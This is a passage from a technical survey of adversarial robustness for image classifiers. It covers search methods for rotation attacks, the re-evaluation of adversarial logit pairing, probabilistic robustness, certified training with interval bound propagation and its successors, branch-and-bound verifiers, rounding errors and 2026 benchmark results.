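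The misses make the measured average penalty too low. If every training picture has such a stretch, with a KL divergence of 0.23 inside it, as in the three-class example, and zero outside, the true average penalty is 0.23. Worst-of-10 finds the stretch on only about 15% of the pictures, so it reports an average of about 0.036. With that average and a lead of 0.5, the limit derived from Markov's inequality is that at most 29% of the pictures can flip, when in fact all of them do.

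The draws in a long training run do not add up to one large test of the finished network, because the weights change at every step. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, 80,000 steps with 64 pictures each gave about 102 visits to every training picture, or about 1,020 draws per picture. If the network had stayed the same throughout, the chance of missing the stretch every time would be about one in 30 million. But about 780 steps passed between two visits to the same picture. A draw in the fortieth epoch (pass through the training data) tested the network as it was then, and later steps may have repaired a failure at 12 degrees and opened another at −7. The most recent evidence about how the finished network handles a picture comes from the last ten draws for that picture, and even those tested a slightly earlier version.

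A random search is more likely to miss failures when fewer of the transformations cause them. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures fail at only a few points on their 775-point grid, while a significant minority fail at a fifth or more. Ten random draws miss every failing point 11% of the time if a fifth of the grid fails, and about 99% of the time if only one point does.

### Grid search against gradient search

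For rotations and shifts, a grid is a much stronger test than random draws or gradient search. The table gives the accuracies Engstrom and colleagues measured under all three, with rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about a tenth of the picture's width. Their gradient search took 200 steps per picture.

| Network | Upright | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
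| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

On the last network, accuracy under gradient search was slightly higher than accuracy on upright pictures, so a developer who ran only this test would conclude that rotations do no harm, even though half of the pictures fail within ten random tries. Engstrom's group plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many low local maxima, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. MNIST had fewer of them, but large flat regions gave the search no direction to follow. Gradient methods work much better on small pixel changes, where the maxima they reach tend to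 have similar values.

But the 775-point grid has a spacing of 2 degrees, so a 1-degree range of angles can fit between two neighbouring grid angles. When Yang and colleagues used a 7,500-point grid, with 75 angles and ten shifts in each direction, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 to 0.8 points on SVHN. The fall was smallest for the networks trained with logit pairing, at 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 2.1 and 2.5 for two versions of adversarial training. They judged these reductions minor and used the coarser grid elsewhere.

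That is reasonable for comparing training methods, since the ranking did not change, but it is weaker evidence about the whole set. If both grids are evenly spaced, the finer one does not contain the coarser one, so a picture can pass at all 7,500 points and still fail at one of the 775. Accuracy on both grids together could therefore be lower than accuracy on either one. A small drop between two grids also does not limit the drop that a third would cause.

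### Adversarial logit pairing under stronger search

Testing a grid of pixel changes is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and trying just two settings for each would take $2^{3072}$ tests. Researchers have to rely on gradient search instead, and a weak search can mislead them badly, as happened with adversarial logit pairing.

In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported ImageNet results in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* for changes of up to 16/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. Their tests were targeted, meaning that the search tries to make the network give one particular wrong label. Adversarial training alone reached 3.9% accuracy, and adding the pairing penalty raised this to 27.9%, against 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The searches took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, but a pixel needs at least sixteen such steps to move from one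 edge of its allowed range to the other.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of attack steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan's team acknowledged the result but replied that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models.

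Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye also plotted the loss around test pictures. Near some of them, the paired model had a lower and bumpier loss than an ordinary one. The search therefore needed more steps, but in the end both networks were about equally easy to fool. A penalty on sampled changes can fall because the damaging changes disappear or because the inner search stops finding them, and the training objective has the same value in both cases.

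Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the re-evaluation to several datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (October 2018). They varied the step size and number of steps, and restarted the search from up to 10,000 random points per picture. They also tested clean logit pairing, a method from Kannan's paper that needs less computation and penalises differences between the scores of two unrelated training pictures. The table shows some of their results, each on 1,000 test pictures. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and "adversarial training" means training on equal parts of original and altered pictures.

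| Network | Default search | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.1% | 9.4% |

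On Tiny ImageNet, the released pairing model looked better than adversarial training under the default search but was much worse under the strongest one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage came from real robustness or from a distortion of the loss that even their strongest search did not overcome.

These failures do not carry over directly to the logit pairing results on rotations and shifts, because Yang and colleagues measured those on a grid. Testing every grid point finds any failure at those points, however bumpy the loss is, but can miss failures between them.

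### What passing every draw establishes

Random draws support a definite statement if someone makes them after training, on a network that no longer changes. Let $s$ be the failing share, the fraction of the allowed range on which the model mislabels a given picture. The chance that $k$ independent draws all pass is $(1-s)^k$. If $s$ is $3/k$ or more, this chance is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{k}\right)^k \le e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

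When all $k$ draws pass, the failing share is therefore below $3/k$ with 95% confidence. The table gives the exact limits for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

| Draws, all passed | Largest failing share at 95% confidence | In degrees, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 15.5 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.018 |

The ten draws used in training would therefore not rule out failures on up to a quarter of the range. If exactly one of the $k$ draws fails, the limit rises from $3/k$ to about $4.7/k$.

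The confidence level applies to each picture separately. If a developer tests 10,000 pictures this way and all of them have failing shares above the limit, about 500 could still pass by luck. For all 10,000 statements to hold together with 95% confidence, the error allowed for each picture has to shrink to 0.05/10,000, which raises the limit to about $12.2/k$, or 1.2% for 1,000 draws.

The limit stays above zero however many angles are drawn. The result also depends on the distribution the angles are drawn from. Uniform draws measure the share of the range that fails, so they provide little information about a user whose camera always hangs at 17 degrees.

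### Probabilistic robustness as a goal

Some researchers argue that a small failing share is the right goal in the first place. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model labels a randomly transformed version of an input correctly, which is one minus the failing share. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, credit the idea to work by Webb and others in 2018. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn it into a training objective with a tolerance $\rho$. In the notation used here, they minimise

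$$\mathbb{P}_{X,Y}\Big[\;\mathbb{P}_{\theta}\big[\text{the model mislabels } T(X,\theta)\big] > \rho\;\Big],$$

the share of inputs whose failing share exceeds $\rho$. A picture that fails on 1 degree out of 60 has a failing share of 1.67%, so it counts as robust at a tolerance of 2% but not at 1%.

For a general loss, they replace the maximum over the set with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the set. If the loss is 3.00 on the 1-degree stretch and 0.105 elsewhere, this number is 0.105 at $\rho = 2\%$ and 3.00 at $\rho = 1\%$. Even $\rho = 0$ is slightly weaker than the true worst case, because a failure at one exact angle has probability zero.

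Robey and colleagues defend the goal mainly by comparing its accuracy and data needs with those of worst-case training. They argue that a few rare changes account for most of the accuracy that worst-case training loses, and that adversarial training overcompensates for them. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, probabilistically robust classifiers lose no accuracy on unaltered inputs. These classifiers can also be trained with no more examples than ordinary learning requires, whereas worst-case learning can need arbitrarily many. In experiments on CIFAR-10, their method beat every baseline by six percentage points when the target was correct answers on 99% of the pixel changes within a limit. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, adds the practical reason that many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable threshold.

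Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir go further and give extreme cases less weight. Their program draws altered pictures from a distribution that favours high losses, then weights each one in proportion to $e^{-c\,\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $c$ is a positive constant. With $c = 1$ and two altered pictures with losses of 0.105 and 3.00, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the weighted loss is 0.26, whereas adversarial training would use only the loss of 3.00.

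They justify this with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that involves a KL divergence and a normalising constant. Written out, these terms cancel, and what remains is the Markov argument that limited wrong answers under the robust loss, now applied to the random changes of a single picture:

$$\text{failing share} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average loss over random changes}}{\ln 2}.$$

If the average loss on the altered versions of a picture is 0.05, at most 7.2% of those versions can fail. The method therefore targets the same average loss as training on randomly altered pictures, but estimates it from samples that concentrate on the difficult cases. The paper reports that probabilistic robustness improved consistently.

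The case for probabilistic robustness is strongest when no one chooses the transformation on purpose. A finite test can also check it, since 300 passing random draws support a tolerance of 1%. But it offers little protection against an attacker who can try many angles. With 179 random tries, the attacker has a 95% chance of hitting the 1-degree stretch of failures that a tolerance of 2% allows. The argument that worst-case robustness reduces accuracy is also weaker for small rotations than for the pixel changes that Robey's group studied. When rotation leaves the label unchanged, the no-trade-off theorem gives no reason for worst-case robustness to reduce accuracy, and on SVHN the penalties did not reduce it.

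### From grid points to the whole range

A finite grid can prove something about every angle if the model's output cannot change too fast between grid points. For a picture with true label $y$, write the margin at angle $\theta$ as

$$m(\theta) = f_y(T(x,\theta)) - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(T(x,\theta)).$$

The label is correct wherever $m(\theta) > 0$. Suppose that $m$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that $|m(\theta)-m(\theta')| \le L\,|\theta-\theta'|$ for all angles in the range. On a grid with spacing $h$ that includes both ends of the range, every angle lies within $h/2$ of some grid point $\theta_i$, and so

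$$m(\theta) \;\ge\; m(\theta_i) - \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

If the margin exceeds $Lh/2$ at every grid point, it is positive everywhere, and the grid test becomes a certificate. With angles $h = 2$ degrees apart and $L = 1.5$ per degree, each grid point needs a margin above 1.5. If shifts are included as well, the margin must exceed the sum of such terms, one for each parameter.

Using the margins at both ends of an interval gives a slightly better condition. If neighbouring grid points have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin between them is at least $(m_1+m_2-Lh)/2$. For margins of 3.0 and 2.6 at points 2 degrees apart, no failure can occur between them if $L$ is below 2.8 per degree.

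The argument depends on the interpolation method. Bilinear interpolation changes pixel values continuously, so a finite $L$ exists despite the kinks. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, pixel values jump, so no finite $L$ exists in general. However, a range of angles produces only finitely many different images, and a program could in principle check them all.

It is hard to prove a small enough $L$. A standard bound multiplies the largest factors by which the layers can each stretch the distance between two inputs. For a plain network of 32 layers, each with a factor of at most 1.5, the product is about 430,000. The margin is a difference of two scores, so its bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 610,000. If rotating a picture by one degree moves it by a distance of 1 in pixel values, then with a margin of 3, covering 60 degrees would require testing about 6 million angles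 for that one picture, even without shifts.

The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose a network's first layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a second layer multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2. Each layer can double a distance, so the product bound is 4, yet the two together never increase any distance. Ten such pairs in a row still have a true constant of 1, while the product bound is about a million.

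The covering argument needs an upper bound on $L$, which the grid cannot provide. The steepest slope between neighbouring grid points is a maximum over the points tried, so it gives only a lower bound. For example, margins of 3.0 and 2.6 at points 2 degrees apart give a slope of 0.2 per degree, even if the margin drops below zero between them and recovers.

A single constant for the whole network must also hold for every possible input, although rotating one picture by up to a fraction of a degree produces inputs in only a tiny region. Bounds computed separately for each small interval can be much tighter. One way to compute them is to find ranges that contain every value the pixels can take within the interval, then pass those ranges through the network. Even these bounds are often loose if the network was not trained with them in mind. Mosbach and colleagues observed in 2018 that proven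 lower bounds on accuracy are usually too small to be useful unless the network is trained to maximise them.

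## Verified loss: training on an upper bound of the worst case

Certified training builds bounds of this kind into the training loss, so that the network learns to keep them tight. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, write $m_j(x') = f_y(x') - f_j(x')$ for the margin of the true label over another label $j$ at a version $x'$ of the picture. At each training step, a fast verifier computes a lower bound $\underline m_j$ on each margin, which is a number with

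$$\underline m_j \le m_j(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in G(x).$$

The cross-entropy loss depends on the scores only through the margins. The verified loss uses the lower bounds in their place:

$$\ell(f(x'),y) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-m_j(x')}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{ver}}(x,y) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

A lower margin always means a higher loss, so the verified loss is at least as high as the loss on any version of the picture. The loss at the version $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack finds is a lower bound, so the worst loss $w(x,y)$ lies between two numbers that a program can compute:

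$$\ell(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y) \;\le\; w(x,y) \;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}(x,y).$$

Adversarial training minimises the number on the left, and certified training minimises the one on the right.

Either number can be far from the worst loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 on which an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no damaging change, although an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify it as a 2. The verified loss can be too high even if every margin bound is exact, because the margins over different wrong labels may be smallest at different versions of the picture. Suppose the margins over two wrong labels are 0 and 2 at one version and 2 and 0 at another. The loss is 0.76 at each version, but both exact lower bounds are 0, which gives a verified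 loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

Nearly all research on certified training, including every experiment in this section, concerns pixel noise, where each pixel value may change independently by at most $\varepsilon$. The transformation set is then a box with one dimension per pixel value, which is convenient for the verifier. Rotations need an extra step that encloses the rotated images in a simple shape.

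### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest common way to bound the margins is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes for every number inside the network an interval that contains all the values it can take. Gowal and colleagues describe the calculation for a network that alternates linear layers with ReLUs:

1. Give each pixel value an interval with centre $c = x$ and radius $r = \varepsilon$.
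2. At a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, compute the new centres and radii as $c' = Wc + b$ and $r' = |W|\,r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU, apply it to both ends, so that the interval from $c'-r'$ to $c'+r'$ becomes the interval from $\max(0, c'-r')$ to $\max(0, c'+r')$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last linear layer, and compute there a lower bound on each margin.

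The absolute values in step 2 account for the worst combination of inputs, in which each one moves in whichever direction changes the output most. For step 4, let $W_y$ and $W_j$ be the rows of the last layer that produce the scores of labels $y$ and $j$. The margin is itself a linear function of the last layer's inputs, so

$$\underline m_j = (W_y - W_j)\,c + (b_y - b_j) - |W_y - W_j|\,r .$$

Subtracting the two labels' weight rows first gives a tighter bound on the margin than bounding the two scores separately. Suppose a single input $z$ between 0 and 1 contributes $2z$ to the true label's score and $1.5z$ to the other. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$ on the margin. Subtracting first gives a margin of $0.5z$, which is never below 0.

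The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice on the picture, far less than an attack with many steps.

### A robust network without a certificate

Intervals can still fail on a very small network. Take a network with two labels, one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and the margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals $|x|$, so the margin is $1.5 - |x|$. It never drops below 0.5, and the network is right on the whole range. The interval calculation gives a different answer:

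| Quantity | True range | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Sum of the two | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Margin | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Loss at the lowest margin | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The intervals for the two ReLUs are exact. The error comes from adding them, because a sum of 2 requires both ReLUs to equal 1 at the same input, which cannot happen. The interval for the margin includes negative values, so the network gets no certificate even though it is robust. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with two inputs, where the wrong label's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, but the intervals allow it to be 0.6 above.

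Training on the verified loss would change such a network. If both ReLUs are multiplied by a weight $a$, the margin is $1.5 - a|x|$ and the interval bound is $1.5 - 2a$. The network is robust for any $a$ between 0 and 1.5, but intervals certify it only if $a$ is below 0.75. The training lowers $a$, which makes the network less sensitive to its input. If classifying other inputs correctly requires $a = 1$, the training reduces accuracy to make the network certifiable, even though it was already robust.

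In a deep network, these errors multiply. Müller and colleagues measured how much each layer widens the average interval and found factors between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers. At the start of training, a ReLU halves the width on average. With a factor of 10, a linear or convolutional layer followed by a ReLU therefore multiplies the radius by 5, and after six such pairs a radius of 2/255 has grown to about 120.

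IBP-trained networks avoid this by having few ReLUs whose input interval contains zero. Such a ReLU is unstable, meaning that the interval doesn't determine whether it passes its input on or outputs zero. For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, Müller and colleagues found that 1.18% of the ReLUs were unstable in a network trained with IBP, compared with 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. These figures support Gowal and colleagues' earlier argument that training adapts the network until the loose bounds become tight.

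More precise bounds usually make worse training losses. Jovanović and others, as cited by Müller and colleagues, attribute this to tighter bounds making the training problem harder to solve. The first results with IBP were strong for their time. Gowal and colleagues cut the share of MNIST test digits without a certificate from 19.32% to 8.05% for changes of up to 0.3, and the share of CIFAR-10 images from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255.

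### What a low verified loss certifies

If the verified loss of a picture is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the network labels every member of the picture's transformation set correctly. The proof takes one line, because

$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\underline m_j}\Big) < \ln 2 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\underline m_j} < 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \underline m_j > 0 \text{ for every } j\neq y .$$

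The last step holds because the terms of the sum are positive, so each one must be below 1. All margins are then positive on the whole set, which is what a certificate guarantees. The calculation uses the true label, so the certified answer is also correct.

With two labels, a certified picture always has a verified loss below $\ln 2$, but with more labels it may not. If there are ten labels and all nine margins have a lower bound of 1, the picture is certified because the bounds are positive, yet the verified loss is $\ln(1 + 9e^{-1}) \approx 1.46$, well above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A program that has the bounds should therefore check their signs instead of comparing the loss with $\ln 2$.

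When only the mean verified loss $V$ over the training set is known, Markov's inequality limits the share of pictures at or above $\ln 2$ to $V/\ln 2$, as it did for the robust loss, so

$$\text{certified share of the training set} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{V}{\ln 2}.$$

A mean verified loss of 0.2 guarantees that at least 71% of the pictures are certified. The bound is nearly sharp, since 1,000 pictures also average 0.2 if 288 have a verified loss just above $\ln 2$ and 712 have a loss near zero. A mean of 0.05 guarantees at least 92.8%, and a mean of 0.5 guarantees only 27.9%. For the mean to guarantee that all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training pictures are certified, it must be below 0.000014.

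The mean must be computed with a single set of weights, so the running average displayed during training does not qualify. To use the inequality, a developer must freeze the weights after training and run IBP over the whole training set once more, with the full $\varepsilon$ for every picture. The result applies only to the training pictures and does not show how many new pictures would get a certificate.

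This conclusion is stronger than any a small invariance penalty allows. The penalty limited label flips only if the lead on the original picture was known and the inner search found the true maximum. The verified loss needs neither condition, but on harder datasets it is seldom low enough for the inequality to be useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Gowal and colleagues, 67.96% of the test pictures had no certificate at 8/255. Each of these has a verified loss of at least 0.693, so the mean over the test set was at least 0.47 and may have been well above the level at which Markov's inequality stops giving a useful bound.

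### Why newer methods give up the bound

Training on the IBP loss alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. In a comparison by Müller and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the IBP-trained network classified 66.84% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Their own method, which gives up the guarantee during training, reached 79.24%, and its certified accuracy was also higher, at 62.84% against 52.85%. All the leading methods of 2026 give up some of the guarantee during training in exchange for accuracy.

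Mixing in another loss is the mildest form. Gowal and colleagues trained on

$$\kappa\,\ell(f(x),y) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{ver}}(x,y),$$

where the mixing weight $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 1/2 during training. They also raised $\varepsilon$ slowly from 0 to its final value and found this necessary for stable training. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the verified loss is just the ordinary loss, so values from early in training describe much smaller sets than the one the developer cares about. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that the schedule for $\kappa$ affects the results strongly and that later work was wrong to drop it.

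A mixed value still implies something about the verified loss. Losses are never negative, so if the verified loss has weight $v$ in a mixture with value $T$, then $L_{\text{ver}} \le T/v$, and the picture has a certificate whenever $T < v \ln 2$. For $v = 1/2$ the threshold drops to 0.347. The same calculation shows how little is left when $v$ is small, as it is in a blend of attack and verified loss called MTL-IBP:

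$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y) + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}(x,y).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the blend certifies a picture only if it is below 0.007. Suppose the verified loss is 5, and the attack finds a loss of 0.05 but misses a version of the picture that the network gets wrong. The blend is then about 0.10, which looks excellent despite the error.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines a family of losses that includes the blend. Each loss in the family equals the attack loss at $\alpha = 0$ and the verified loss at $\alpha = 1$, and rises continuously between them. Another member, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss. If the attack finds a margin of 2 and the bound is −3, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ the mixed margin is 1.5 and CC-IBP gives a loss of 0.20, while MTL-IBP gives 0.42. The paper proves that CC-IBP never exceeds MTL-IBP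 when the loss function is convex. For any given picture, some $\alpha$ makes a loss in this family equal the true worst-case loss, but nobody knows which $\alpha$, and it differs from picture to picture.

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, computes interval bounds only for a small box inside the allowed set. An attack finds a damaging version of the picture, and the program centres a box of radius $\tau = \lambda\varepsilon$ on it, shifting the centre inwards if the box would extend outside the allowed set. The ratio $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary IBP and values near 0 approach adversarial training.

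In the small network with two ReLUs, an attack would find $x = 1$, where the margin is lowest. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the program moves the centre to 0.8 and the box runs from 0.6 to 1. The second ReLU is always zero on this box, so the bound on the margin is exactly 0.5 and the loss is the true worst-case loss of 0.47, compared with 0.97 under ordinary IBP. But if the network also failed somewhere near $x = -0.3$, the box would miss the failure and the loss would stay at 0.47, below $\ln 2$. For a CIFAR-10 picture and $\lambda = 0.05$, the box covers only $0.05^{3072}$ of the full volume, less than one part in $10^{3996}$.

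Müller and colleagues state that their loss is not a sound bound for the whole set, and justify it by its effect on training. They measured how closely the gradient of each training loss matches the direction of the ordinary loss's gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The agreement was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with $\lambda = 0.05$, so a training step that lowers the SABR loss works less against ordinary accuracy than one that lowers the IBP loss.

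As Müller and colleagues reduced $\lambda$, the accuracy that intervals could certify for the trained network dropped quickly, although training had used intervals throughout. The accuracy certified by a much more precise verifier first rose and then fell. Kaulen and colleagues retrained a network with a published SABR configuration for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified 46.29% of the test images with CROWN, a fast verifier that bounds the outputs by linear functions of the input instead of intervals. The original paper had reported 62.84% with the precise verifier. For these networks, then, the loss value computed in training certifies nothing, and most of the evidence comes from a slow verifier run after training.

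### Branch and bound

The precise verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases until each case is easy. If the bounds on a picture's margins are not all positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases. In one case the ReLU's input is at least zero and passes through unchanged. In the other the input is negative and the output is zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, which makes the bounds tighter. The verifier closes a case when its bounds are positive and splits it again otherwise. The picture gets a certificate when every case is closed. The search stops early if it finds a version of the picture that the network mislabels.

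One split is enough to certify the network with two ReLUs, which plain intervals could not certify. If the input of the first ReLU is at least zero, $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, and the margin is at least $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. The other case gives the same bound by symmetry.

Larger networks may need far more cases. Müller and colleagues found that 3.67% of the ReLUs were unstable in a SABR-trained network. At that rate, a network with 10,000 ReLUs would have 367 unstable ones and up to $2^{367}$ combinations. With good bounds, the verifier settles most cases long before it reaches individual combinations, but no known method avoids the exponential growth in general. In 2017, Katz and others proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so an algorithm that always ran in time polynomial in the network's size would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large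 class of problems that have none known.

Researchers therefore set a time limit per picture and count a picture as uncertified when the time runs out, which can only lower the certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per picture. Verifying the selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours, and verifying the MTL-IBP networks took 1,311. With a limit of 100 seconds, the totals fell to 227 and 208 hours, and the comparison between the methods gave the same result. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more pictures.

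Extra verification time does little for networks whose training ignored verification. De Palma (2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*) ran branch and bound on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. The network withstood strong attacks on 73.26% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind intervals and branch and bound assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format on graphics processors, holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,003 becomes 100,000,000. Suppose a margin's lower bound is

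$$100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}003 + 1 = -2 .$$

In 32-bit arithmetic the result is $0 + 1 = 1$, so the verifier would compute a positive margin and wrongly certify the picture. The numbers inside a trained network are normally much smaller, and so are the rounding errors, but a wrong certificate is still possible whenever a bound is close enough to zero.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid for the network as a mathematical function by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up at each operation, though this slows it down. The deployed network also rounds, and another program or processor may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different score. A complete guarantee for a deployed system would have to cover the arithmetic that the system performs.

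Verifiers differ in how they treat floating-point arithmetic. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the teams' own descriptions of their tools. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic. The description of the winner, α,β-CROWN, mentions 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but makes no such claim, and most of the certified accuracies from 2026 rely on this verifier. The competition discourages wrong answers by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. But if tools disagree, the one that reports that the network fails has to produce an input that demonstrates it, so a false certificate goes unpunished when no tool finds such an input.

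Rounding errors probably change the published certified accuracies very little, because they affect whether a picture is certified only when its bounds are almost exactly zero. A developer certifying a single safety-critical input has more reason to insist on a verifier that controls rounding, or at least to reject certificates with tiny margins.

### Results for pixel noise in 2026

Each certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can mislead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead compared each method's Pareto front, which is the set of its networks for which no other network trained by that method is better on one accuracy and at least as good on the other. For each method and dataset, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings on the same seven-layer convolutional network, and then α,β-CROWN verified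 the best resulting networks.

Two other papers from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy by distillation, in which a network in training, the student, learns to imitate a finished one, the teacher. Their teachers are adversarially trained networks, which are accurate and withstand attacks but are hard to verify. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss to pull the student's activations before the last layer towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which replaces the attack term in the blend with the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the original picture and the student's on the attacked one. It leaves the verified loss unchanged.

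The table gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. For the first three rows, Kaulen and colleagues list two networks per method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
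| SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist, De Palma | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Methods that give up a sound training loss do much better than IBP at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, their certified accuracy is about the same as IBP's, and their ordinary accuracy is only a few points higher. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger changes has stalled. The IBP networks of Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% at 8/255 in 2018.

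The differences between the newer methods are small and depend on the tuning. Kaulen and colleagues treat gaps of up to 0.5 points as noise because that was the largest standard deviation they saw across training runs. AD-CERT leads tuned MTL-IBP by 0.54 points at 2/255. Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet among the methods they compare, but the retuned MTL-IBP network's is 2.5 points higher, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. They also reran CC-Dist with their own settings and teacher and got a certified accuracy of 59.80% at 2/255, compared with the 64.43% average De Palma had reported over six runs. They say further tuning might narrow this gap.

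The absolute figures are probably too high as well, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of choosing settings by accuracy on the test images. When they instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every front at 2/255 and almost every front at 8/255 got worse. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but the rest comes from fitting the settings to the test set.

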